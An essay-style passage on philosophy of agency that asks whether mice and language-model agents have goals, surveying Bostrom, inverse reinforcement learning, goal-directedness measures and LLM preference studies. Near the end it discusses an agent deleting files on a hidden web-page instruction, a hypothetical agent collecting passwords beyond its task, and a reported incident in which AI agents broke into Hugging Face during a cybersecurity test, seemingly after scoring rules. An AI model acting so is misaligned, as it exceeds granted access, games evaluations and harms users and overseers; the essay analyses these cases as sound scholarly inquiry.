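In a sequel from October 2024, *Galatea and the windup toy*, Villarreal imagines a clockwork woman with a plan for every situation her maker foresaw, and a living copy of her called Galatea. Galatea can aim at kindness, or at an invention that doesn't exist yet, because she can define a goal by its relations to other ideas. Physicists look for a theory of quantum gravity this way, knowing only what it would have to do. Villarreal thinks an agent with a rigid goal couldn't do this. But a program can use a fixed test for whether something does what is needed and search for anything that passes, so a fixed goal can lead to new discoveries.

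All of this concerns the content of what the cheese means to the program, which, if Villarreal is right, depends on what else the program understands. He doesn't show that the cheese matters more to the program when its meaning is more complicated.

### Reflecting on a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's thesis for intelligence as he defines it. They dispute an argument that combines the thesis with the premise that machines will become superintelligent and escape human control, to conclude that AI could wipe out humanity.

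When people defend the second premise, they usually imagine a mind like ours but better at everything, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. Müller and Cannon think such a mind could ask whether its goals were worth having, just as a person brought up to count sand could think about it and stop. Bostrom's thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. A chess program has a great deal of this ability but no information about anything beyond its 64 squares, so it is hard to see how it would escape anyone's control. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

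A defender of the argument could say that a general intelligence might reflect on its goals and keep them, and Bostrom explains why it might. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, so a sand-counter would have reason to keep its interest in sand, since it would count less sand without it. Müller and Cannon point out that people do sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones. But this shows only that some intelligent agents do so, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that others that don't are possible. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would have reason to change its final goals, such as adopting the goal of keeping its promises so that others could trust it.

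If a machine did reflect as Müller and Cannon expect, significance could affect its behaviour. A machine that asks whether sand is worth counting is making the kind of judgement that counts as significance under the guise of the good. A forecaster whose model listed only the goal "count sand" would be wrong if the machine decided that counting was pointless. He could preserve predictive separation by adding the standards by which the machine judges its goals, but then his model would include what the machine thinks worthwhile, although he still wouldn't need to know whether it feels anything.

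### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

So far we have taken the machine's goal as given, but often we can see only what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use an agent's behaviour to infer the rewards it seems to pursue. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed a problem with these methods. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the field's classical results. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no action earns more than any other, so whatever the agent does is optimal. This reward function fits a mouse that runs to the cheese, one that runs away from it and one that turns in circles.

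We could rule this out by requiring that the agent's actual behaviour get more reward than the alternatives. But a reward for doing exactly what the agent did would still fit, as with the shopper's apples and oranges. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, is not enough to identify the reward if the agent may be irrational. In that case, they argued, we have to infer both the reward and the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions.

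Suppose a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time. Here are three explanations:

| What the mouse gets from cheese | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| A reward of 1 | It takes the more rewarding path 80% of the time |
| A reward of −1 | It takes the less rewarding path 80% of the time |
| No reward | It follows a rule to go towards cheese 80% of the time |

The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, because it only reverses the reward and the planner. The third may be the simplest. More observations wouldn't help us choose, since all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every maze that offers a choice between cheese and no cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't provide them.

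This isn't a problem for predictive separation, since a forecaster can use either explanation. But someone who wants to help the mouse has to choose, because she should give it cheese if the first explanation is true and take the cheese away if the second is. She might watch its face as it eats, but a grimace is evidence that the mouse dislikes cheese only if she assumes that grimaces are a sign of things going badly for it. An assumption about significance could therefore help us identify a goal, but so could other assumptions, such as that mice are usually good at getting what they want.

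### Agent or device

"Agents and Devices" (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, builds such assumptions into a definition. A device turns inputs into outputs, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. The method calculates the probability that a system is an agent or a device, given its behaviour. According to "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, the method uses a prior that favours goals a short computer program can express. It also assumes that an agent normally takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random.

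A simplified calculation shows the idea. A mouse faces eight new mazes, each with a good route to the cheese and a bad one. If it is an agent that picks at random 20% of the time, it will take the good route with probability 0.9, because half of its random picks will also be good. If it is a device whose rules have nothing to do with these mazes, the probability is 0.5. Suppose it takes the good route in the first seven mazes and the bad one in the last. The ratio of the two probabilities is

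(0.9⁷ × 0.1) / 0.5⁸ ≈ 12.2.

Even if we first thought the mouse was four times as likely to be a device as an agent, the odds are now about 3 to 1 that it is an agent.

Whether the agent hypothesis does better depends on which devices we compare it with. In simple mazes, a device that follows the smell of cheese might do just as well as an agent. The agent hypothesis does better when the mazes vary so much that no short rule covers them all, which is also when Bennett's unity condition would permit a goal explanation.

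"Discovering Agents" (2022), by Zachary Kenton and five co-authors, relies on experiments instead. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rebuilt a maze so that the left-hand corridor led to the food on the right, a mouse would pass this test by learning to turn left when it smelled food on the right. A clockwork mouse that always followed the smell would fail. The devaluation experiments with rats changed the value of an outcome, whereas this test changes which action leads to it.

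Kenton and his co-authors apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater has been changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. This gives a precise description of a derived goal as one for which the designers do the adapting.

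MacDermott and colleagues see two limitations in this approach. The researcher has to label by hand which variables describe what happens and which describe how one thing depends on another. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, although some behaviours seem more goal-directed than others.

### A mouse at a junction

Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, puts a number on how much Dennett's intentional stance helps us predict a system.

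Suppose a mouse comes to a junction, smells whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and turns towards it with probability 0.8. We want to know how goal-directed this is with respect to a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. First, we need to know how a mouse with that utility function would behave. We shouldn't assume that it always gets the cheese, since an agent can pursue a goal imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility the mouse could achieve and, for each one, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. These behaviours follow the Boltzmann formula that alignment researchers use to model human error, so the predicted probability of turning towards the cheese is

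*P*ᵦ(towards) = exp(*β*) / (exp(*β*) + exp(−*β*)),

where *β* again measures reliability. If *β* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, the probability is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

Next, we choose the *β* that best predicts what the mouse does, and compare its predictions with those of someone who thinks the mouse turns at random. In a case like this the general formula is

MEG = max E[Σ (log *P*ᵦ(*d*) − log (1/*n*))],

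where *d* is the option the mouse takes and *n* is the number of options. We add up the differences over all the mouse's decisions, average over its behaviour (E), and take the highest value that any *β* gives. The best *β* for this mouse is the one that predicts 0.8, so with logarithms to base 2,

MEG = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 for the same mouse. A mouse that turned at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

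We can read the score as the average amount of evidence that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. If it faces ten separate junctions and turns towards the cheese at eight of them, the evidence adds up to about 2.8 bits. This means that assuming the mouse is pursuing the cheese makes its turns about seven times as probable as assuming it is moving at random.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, because knowing the utility function lets us predict its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance, but they use the simpler version.

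Doubling the utilities makes no difference either, because halving *β* then gives the same predictions. This is deliberate, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, but it means we can't use the score to tell whether cheese matters twice as much to one mouse as to another. If we don't know what the mouse wants from the cheese, we can try different utility functions and use the highest score. Since the scale doesn't matter, there are only three to try: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent.

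MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. An agent started in the top left corner and tried to reach the top right, and at each move there was a 30% chance that wind would push it one square further up. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score on the measure fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they used an agent that played optimally and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier, because success was weaker evidence that it was trying. But when they searched for a utility function instead of using the true goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

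They also prove a result that makes it harder to find a goal's content. If a decision affects a goal only through some intermediate state, the agent will score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the goal. Suppose the mouse gets cheese if and only if it reaches one particular corner. It will then seem at least as interested in the corner as in the cheese. An experimenter would have to move the cheese to find out which the mouse wants.

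### No cheese, a black hole and a legal right

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure is objective, although the philosophers and computer scientists who use them often speak as if they were detecting something in the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the maze. The mouse then can't get any cheese whatever it does, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns. Even if the mouse wanted to reach the black hole, moving at random would get it there just as well.

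MEG is 0 in the first case, and also in the second if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score, so every mouse is equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a low score means a lack of evidence, and that a system may still have a goal. This is a good answer, but it means the measure gives no information about whether the man whose keys are in a taxi has a goal. To get a useful score, we would have to include flats where the keys might have been in a drawer, and someone has to decide which flats.

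Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It might want to eat now, claim the cheese for later, or only stop being hungry. If its goal is to "obtain" cheese, they ask, would a legal right to the cheese satisfy it? The experimenter can rule out some of these goals by offering the mouse a choice, as she did with the wax and the odourless fat. But we can always add another condition to a goal, so no finite series of experiments can test every condition.

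A second mouse also makes the measure harder to calculate. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, A may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. B's best move depends on what A is trying to do, and A's may likewise depend on B. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this mutual dependence soon makes the calculation unmanageable. That is a practical limit on the measure and doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals.

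They also doubt that we could find a goal by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They conclude that different networks can achieve the same goal in such different ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They acknowledge that the result may be due to the program they used. On Butlin's account, a network that only sorts examples doesn't have a goal.

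Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but the fit depends on the system as well as the model. If we keep the model and replace the mouse with one that turns at random, the score drops from 0.28 to 0. Dennett could say that the score reflects a real pattern, while agreeing that an observer who used other variables might find a different one.

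### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues make a more general argument about agency, using four conditions adapted from the definition by Barandiaran and his co-authors. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that to apply any of these conditions, we must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

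The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Kenton and his co-authors acknowledge that whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model. We could also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it's a rock, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we require the rule itself to change.

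These are good examples, but Abel and colleagues go further and call the choices arbitrary. Some choices of frame may be much better than others. If we drew a boundary around the left half of a mouse and the air beside it, it would be very hard to predict where that object would go next. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain. They haven't yet given a precise definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim.

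They also weaken the condition an enactivist would use against them, that an agent must mark itself off by its own activity. An enactivist could answer part of the argument by saying that a cell's boundary exists whether or not anyone chooses to draw it, but even Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of viability depends on a scientist's choices.

Neither paper supports the view that goals require significance, although people who hold it might welcome both. They might think that if behaviour and formal models can't determine whether the mouse wants cheese or just the corner, perhaps only what matters to the mouse can. But knowing that a meal would matter to a starving mouse doesn't tell us what it is after. Anyone who attributes significance also has to decide where the mouse's boundary lies and which of its states count as feelings or needs, so Abel and colleagues could repeat their argument.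 Their claim is as much a problem for someone who says a chess program simply has no goals as for someone who says it simply has them.

Rajcic and Søgaard's examples suggest that the score doesn't fully describe what the mouse wants, but they don't show that adding significance would improve the forecast. We could look for such an improvement by calculating MEG with and without a variable that might represent significance, such as hunger.

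Suppose the mouse is hungry half the time. It turns towards the cheese with probability 0.95 when hungry and 0.65 when full, which averages 0.8. If the utility depends only on the cheese, we have to make the same prediction for both states, and the score is 0.28 bits as before. If we let the value of cheese depend on hunger, we can make a separate prediction for each state, and the score is about 0.71 bits when the mouse is hungry and 0.07 when it's full, or 0.39 on average.

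So a forecaster who ignored hunger would lose about 0.11 bits of information at each junction. But as with Keramati and Gutkin's rule, he can recover this information by recording the mouse's state, without explaining why that state matters to the mouse.

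## From 2022: whether language-model agents have goals of their own

Unlike a mouse, a chatbot can answer when asked what it wants, and the public has been able to ask one since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The answer is weak evidence of the model's own goals, because a language model learns from people's writing how people describe what they want. But developers have also turned language models into agents that can run programs, search the web and work through long tasks, so researchers can compare the models' answers with their behavior.

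### Effort and ability

MEG gives a low score to a mouse with a poor sense of smell, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the resources and abilities one has to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

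In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement contains a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so measuring every block several times gives a more accurate estimate. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors in that test to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

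Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, the simulation gives 17.2, and the model's towers average 16.1. The model's score is (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model whose best possible average was 16.1 would score 1 if it reached that height.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures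 something stable about each model. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about present systems.

Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model with those further goals would measure less, so measuring less need not mean that it didn't care enough about the towers. The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which improved its results, or that its answer didn't matter, which made them worse. A person might stop caring on hearing that the answer didn't matter, but the model may only have used this as information about how much work the user wanted.

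Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, to find its way to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. We could describe this as a weak second goal of getting keys, or as a habit, since keys are usually worth having in stories and games.

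Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid, including the position of the goal square, from the model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard did not manage this with their small networks. However, a map that marks the goal square doesn't by itself show that the model is trying to get there, because a spectator could have the same map.

### Five hundred outcomes

Everitt and colleagues gave the models their goal, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that developers hadn't deliberately put there. They listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and required them to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair more than once and swapped the order, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

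They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, this is Φ(0.6/0.6) = Φ(1), or about 84%.

If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, like those of the man with tea, coffee and juice. The largest models had circular preferences for less than 1% of sets. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

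Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted the utility of saving *N* lives in a country with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, then *N*₁ lives in the first are worth *N*₂ in the second when *N*₁/*N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*). By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life, although the model might deny such a preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have values "in a meaningful sense".

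In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings don't hold up when a model can also say it is indifferent. This is a serious objection, because a forced choice can turn the slightest leaning into a preference. Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions, which guards against some effects of order but not against the effect of a forced choice.

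Other researchers have compared ways of finding out what models prefer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how one asks about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its actions substantially better than the preferences it states.

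In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. Models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. Nearly all of them most liked the questions that Wang and colleagues had constructed from what models write when free to choose any topic.

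Wang and colleagues call this last preference "leisure"-seeking, but it may only show that a model tends to pick the question whose answer it was most likely to write anyway. The aversion to tedium is harder to explain because training often rewards models for doing tedious work, though the text they learn from must contain many complaints about it. We can use either preference to predict a model's next choice without assuming that it finds sorting words unpleasant.

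### Preferences that don't motivate

If an outcome matters to someone, we expect her to work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of language models. They had seven models choose between outcomes and used the choices to fit a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave each model writing tasks, including essays and translations, for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was sometimes high in its ranking and sometimes low. A panel of other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

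| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The result for prizes is indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in ranking made no difference. The appeal to do its best shows that the models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prize at all. One might suspect that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, but then it is surprising that harmful prizes made their work worse. (Perhaps training against helping with harmful projects has this effect whether or not the model believes the project is real.)

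Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings aren't "desires" of the kind that motivate animals. Schmidt's patients with brain damage showed a similar gap between reacting to a prize and working for it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is also close to a fair test of predictive separation, because they fixed each model's ranking before using it to predict how well the model would write. The prediction failed, and a critic could say this was because the outcomes didn't matter to the models.

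But another goal model predicts the results much better. If a model's goal is to do what the prompt asks, we should expect an appeal for effort to work and a prize to make no difference. We don't need to mention significance to make that forecast either. So the experiment gives us good reason to distrust rankings of imaginary outcomes as a guide to a model's goals, but it doesn't show that we need to know what matters to the model. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that newer ones might behave differently.

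### What a chatbot wants

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung sets a low standard for having goals. Following Dennett, he says that a system has a goal if attributing it helps us predict, understand or control the system's behavior. By this standard, a pocket calculator has no goals, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state, but a chess program has some. Dung thinks a system can be more or less of an agent along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, planning, acting for reasons, and efficacy, which means affecting the world without someone else's help.

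ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy on this account, because it does nothing until someone types a prompt. A language model that only produces text also lacks efficacy. But if a developer gives the same model control of a computer, it becomes more of an agent in Dung's sense, even if its goals stay the same and nothing new matters to it.

Dung thinks the best goal to attribute to a large model trained only on text is accurate text prediction. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask what a finished chatbot wants, and look for the desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. A desire to predict text seems to fit that behaviour poorly. If someone types "What is the capital of Australia?", the next line on a web page might well be another quiz question, whereas a chatbot answers "Canberra". A desire to help fits better. But Wang and colleagues found that models avoid unwelcome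 truths even when the truth would help, and a desire for approval may fit those cases better.

Butlin's answer depends on whether developers trained the model to act for later rewards. A model that has learned only to predict the next word of existing texts is like AlexNet, since its guess doesn't affect which word comes next. But an agent rewarded for repairing software can learn to run a test first because the result will help it later, so reinforcement learning could give a language model goals it didn't have before.

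According to Dung, Butlin also holds that some of these systems act for reasons, because they represent what their actions lead to and how valuable the results are. Dung regards this as only a more advanced kind of goal-directedness. In his view, a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. This brings in one form of significance, since a system that endorsed its reasons might be judging its ends worth pursuing. But Dung requires such reflection only for acting for reasons, which is one dimension of agency, so a system can have goals without it.

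In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea adds that an agent's outputs should fit together. In his example, he likes food but also wants his friends' respect, so he doesn't gorge himself at a buffet. If he weighed these goals differently from minute to minute, he would keep undoing what he had just done. Anyone who attributes goals from patterns in behaviour already assumes some coherence, because without it there would be no pattern. Someone who instead looks for representations of goals inside a system has to require coherence separately, since a system could contain several excellent planners that work against each other.

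By this standard, Mazeika and colleagues' models are coherent from one choice to the next, but Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that the coherence doesn't extend from choosing to working. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and people often fall short of it too. Coherence doesn't require that anything matter to the system, because a program can weigh two numbers consistently.

### Nothing to lose

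Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued in "Transforming Agency" (2024) that language models aren't autonomous agents because they don't meet the conditions of the 2009 definition that Barandiaran had helped to write. A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself by its own activity, and it doesn't set the norms by which its answers succeed or fail. They compared it to a library that talks. The model's answers have the structure of purposeful speech because the people who wrote its training texts had purposes.

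The biologist Johannes Jaeger and four co-authors reached a similar conclusion the same year, in "Naturalizing Relevance Realization", by asking how anything becomes relevant. An algorithm works on a problem that someone has already defined, whereas an organism first has to pick out what is relevant from surroundings that don't come divided into problems. Jaeger and his co-authors argue that an organism can do this because it has to keep itself alive. On this view, a system with nothing at stake can solve problems but has no goals of its own.

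This argument faces the same difficulty as Haugeland's essay if it is read as an account of what machines can do, because language models can often pick out what is relevant although they have nothing to lose. It is stronger as a claim about whether a machine's goals are its own. If a company reassigns an agent from booking flights to answering complaints, the agent keeps no attachment to its old task, whereas a person who changed jobs might miss the old one.

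The case is less clear when an agent adopts a subgoal that nobody assigned. Suppose the agent booking flights starts collecting passwords because they speed up its work. Its employer wouldn't want this, so the subgoal isn't derived as simply as a thermostat's goal is. But the agent wouldn't collect passwords if nobody had asked it to book flights. Barandiaran and Almendros can therefore say that the subgoal gets whatever point it has from the employer's goal.

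### What counts as the system's own act

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that AI researchers usually assume their systems are agents without asking how they could be. He separates two questions. The first is whether a particular behaviour is something the system does or something that merely happens to it. If I raise my hand to greet someone, I have acted, but not if a magnetic pulse to my brain makes the hand rise. The second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers rarely ask this about healthy adults, but Wong thinks that with machines we must ask it before the first question, because if a machine can't act, none of its behaviour is something it does.

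He describes two ways to find out whether a machine is an agent. In the architectural approach, we start with clear examples of agents, identify which features of their structure allow them to act, and look for the same features in the machine. In the behavioural approach, we watch the machine as a biologist would watch an unknown species, and ask whether its behaviour makes sense only as action. Dung's account of goals is behavioural, while Barandiaran and Almendros look for a certain organisation.

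Wong illustrates the first question by comparing an output that a machine produces through learning with one caused by a glitch in a circuit. Language-model agents provide harder examples. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files because a web page it was reading contained a hidden instruction to do so. No circuit failed, and the agent selected the command by its usual process. Yet whoever wrote the instruction seems to have moved the agent much as the magnetic pulse moved my arm. We might call the deletion the agent's own act if it could have weighed the instruction against its task and ignored it. That test concerns how the agent responds to instructions, so we could apply it without deciding whether the files or the task mattered to the agent.

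It can also be unclear whether the system that acted was the model, one running copy of it, or a group of copies that share information. If one copy finds a password and another uses it, neither has carried out the whole break-in. Shea's idea of unity of purpose may be the best guide to whether the group acted as a single agent.

### Answers or scores

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August into whether the agents were seeking the answers to the test or an understanding of how it was scored. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scoring.

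Whether the agents want the scoring rules or the answers is a question about the content of their goal, like whether a mouse is after cheese or the corner where the cheese usually lies. Either goal could explain a break-in. One could tell them apart by giving agents the rules and seeing whether they still look for the answers, or by giving them the answers and seeing whether they still look for the rules. The difference matters for prevention because telling agents how they are scored might remove their reason for breaking in if they want the rules, but would do little to stop them if they want the answers.

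Even if we had known beforehand that a high score mattered to the agents, we wouldn't have known whether they would look for answers or for scoring rules. And if nothing had mattered to them, the same plans would have served the goal of a high score equally well.

Knowing what mattered to an agent might have helped with a narrower forecast about its persistence. Perhaps an agent that cared about its score would keep looking for the rules after someone cancelled the test, while an indifferent one would stop. But we can measure this directly by cancelling some tests and recording what agents do. Zhou and Ackerman's results also suggest that an agent's stated preferences would poorly predict how hard it would try. Nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that a theory of what mattered to the agents would have improved the forecast.

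### Blame and respect

If agents look for scoring rules because their training rewarded high scores, that is a reason to hold the developer responsible for such a break-in, whatever the agents care about. Blaming the agents themselves is harder to justify. If blame is meant to make someone regret what they did, it can't work on a system to which nothing matters. If it is only meant to point out a reason and change future conduct, a system that responds to reasons might be a suitable target even if it feels nothing. In either case, engineers can correct the system without blaming it.

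Moral standing depends more directly on significance. A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that we can wrong it and not just damage it. Many philosophers, including Peter Singer and Korsgaard, think this requires consciousness. Mogensen argues that there may be two routes to moral standing. We may owe concern to beings whose lives can go well or badly for them, and respect to beings that can govern themselves. Most adults qualify both ways, so it is hard to tell whether self-government alone would be enough.

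Mogensen therefore imagines Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She can reflect on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, and acts on them. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. He thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and nothing in the description implies that she has emotions, moods, pleasures or pains.

Mogensen then argues that without any such feelings Artemis's life can't go well or badly for her. Something can be good for someone only if it resonates with her, and nothing resonates with Artemis. The philosopher Dale Dorsey disagrees. He describes a lawyer, Stan, who judges that he would be better off in a small town near his family but is so burnt out that he feels nothing at the thought of moving. Dorsey holds that Stan still values living there. Mogensen answers that Stan probably still has a disposition to enjoy it,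 which his exhaustion hides. If Stan were full of energy and became glum whenever he visited, we would think he was wrong about what was good for him.

One might also doubt that Artemis could act for reasons without feeling anything, since Quinn's man with the radios doesn't seem to act for reasons either. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks the man lacks a feeling of desire. Mogensen holds that the man's action would be intelligible if he had either that feeling or a judgement that turning on radios was good. Artemis does judge her actions to be good, so we can understand what she does.

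If he is right, we could wrong Artemis by overruling her decisions even though this wouldn't make her life worse. We already think that a surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her, even if she is healthier afterwards. This supports the claim that respect is different from concern for welfare. But the patient also has feelings, and an opponent can say that her choices deserve respect only because things can go well or badly for her. On that view, there is nobody to wrong when we overrule Artemis. The example can't settle this, because it would need a patient who felt nothing.

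An opponent could instead accept that autonomy deserves respect and argue that it requires consciousness. Mogensen acknowledges that some views of this kind are plausible. If one of them is true, Artemis must be conscious, though she might still be like Chalmers's Vulcans, who have experiences but no pleasure or suffering.

Current language models don't clearly resemble Artemis. They can write sensible judgements about what is worth doing, but their values come from training they couldn't accept or refuse, which might count as the sort of manipulation she has escaped. Mogensen presents his conditions as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary, so failing to meet them wouldn't prove that a model lacks it. And if judging an end worth pursuing is a way for it to matter, respect for Artemis still depends on her ends mattering to her in some way.
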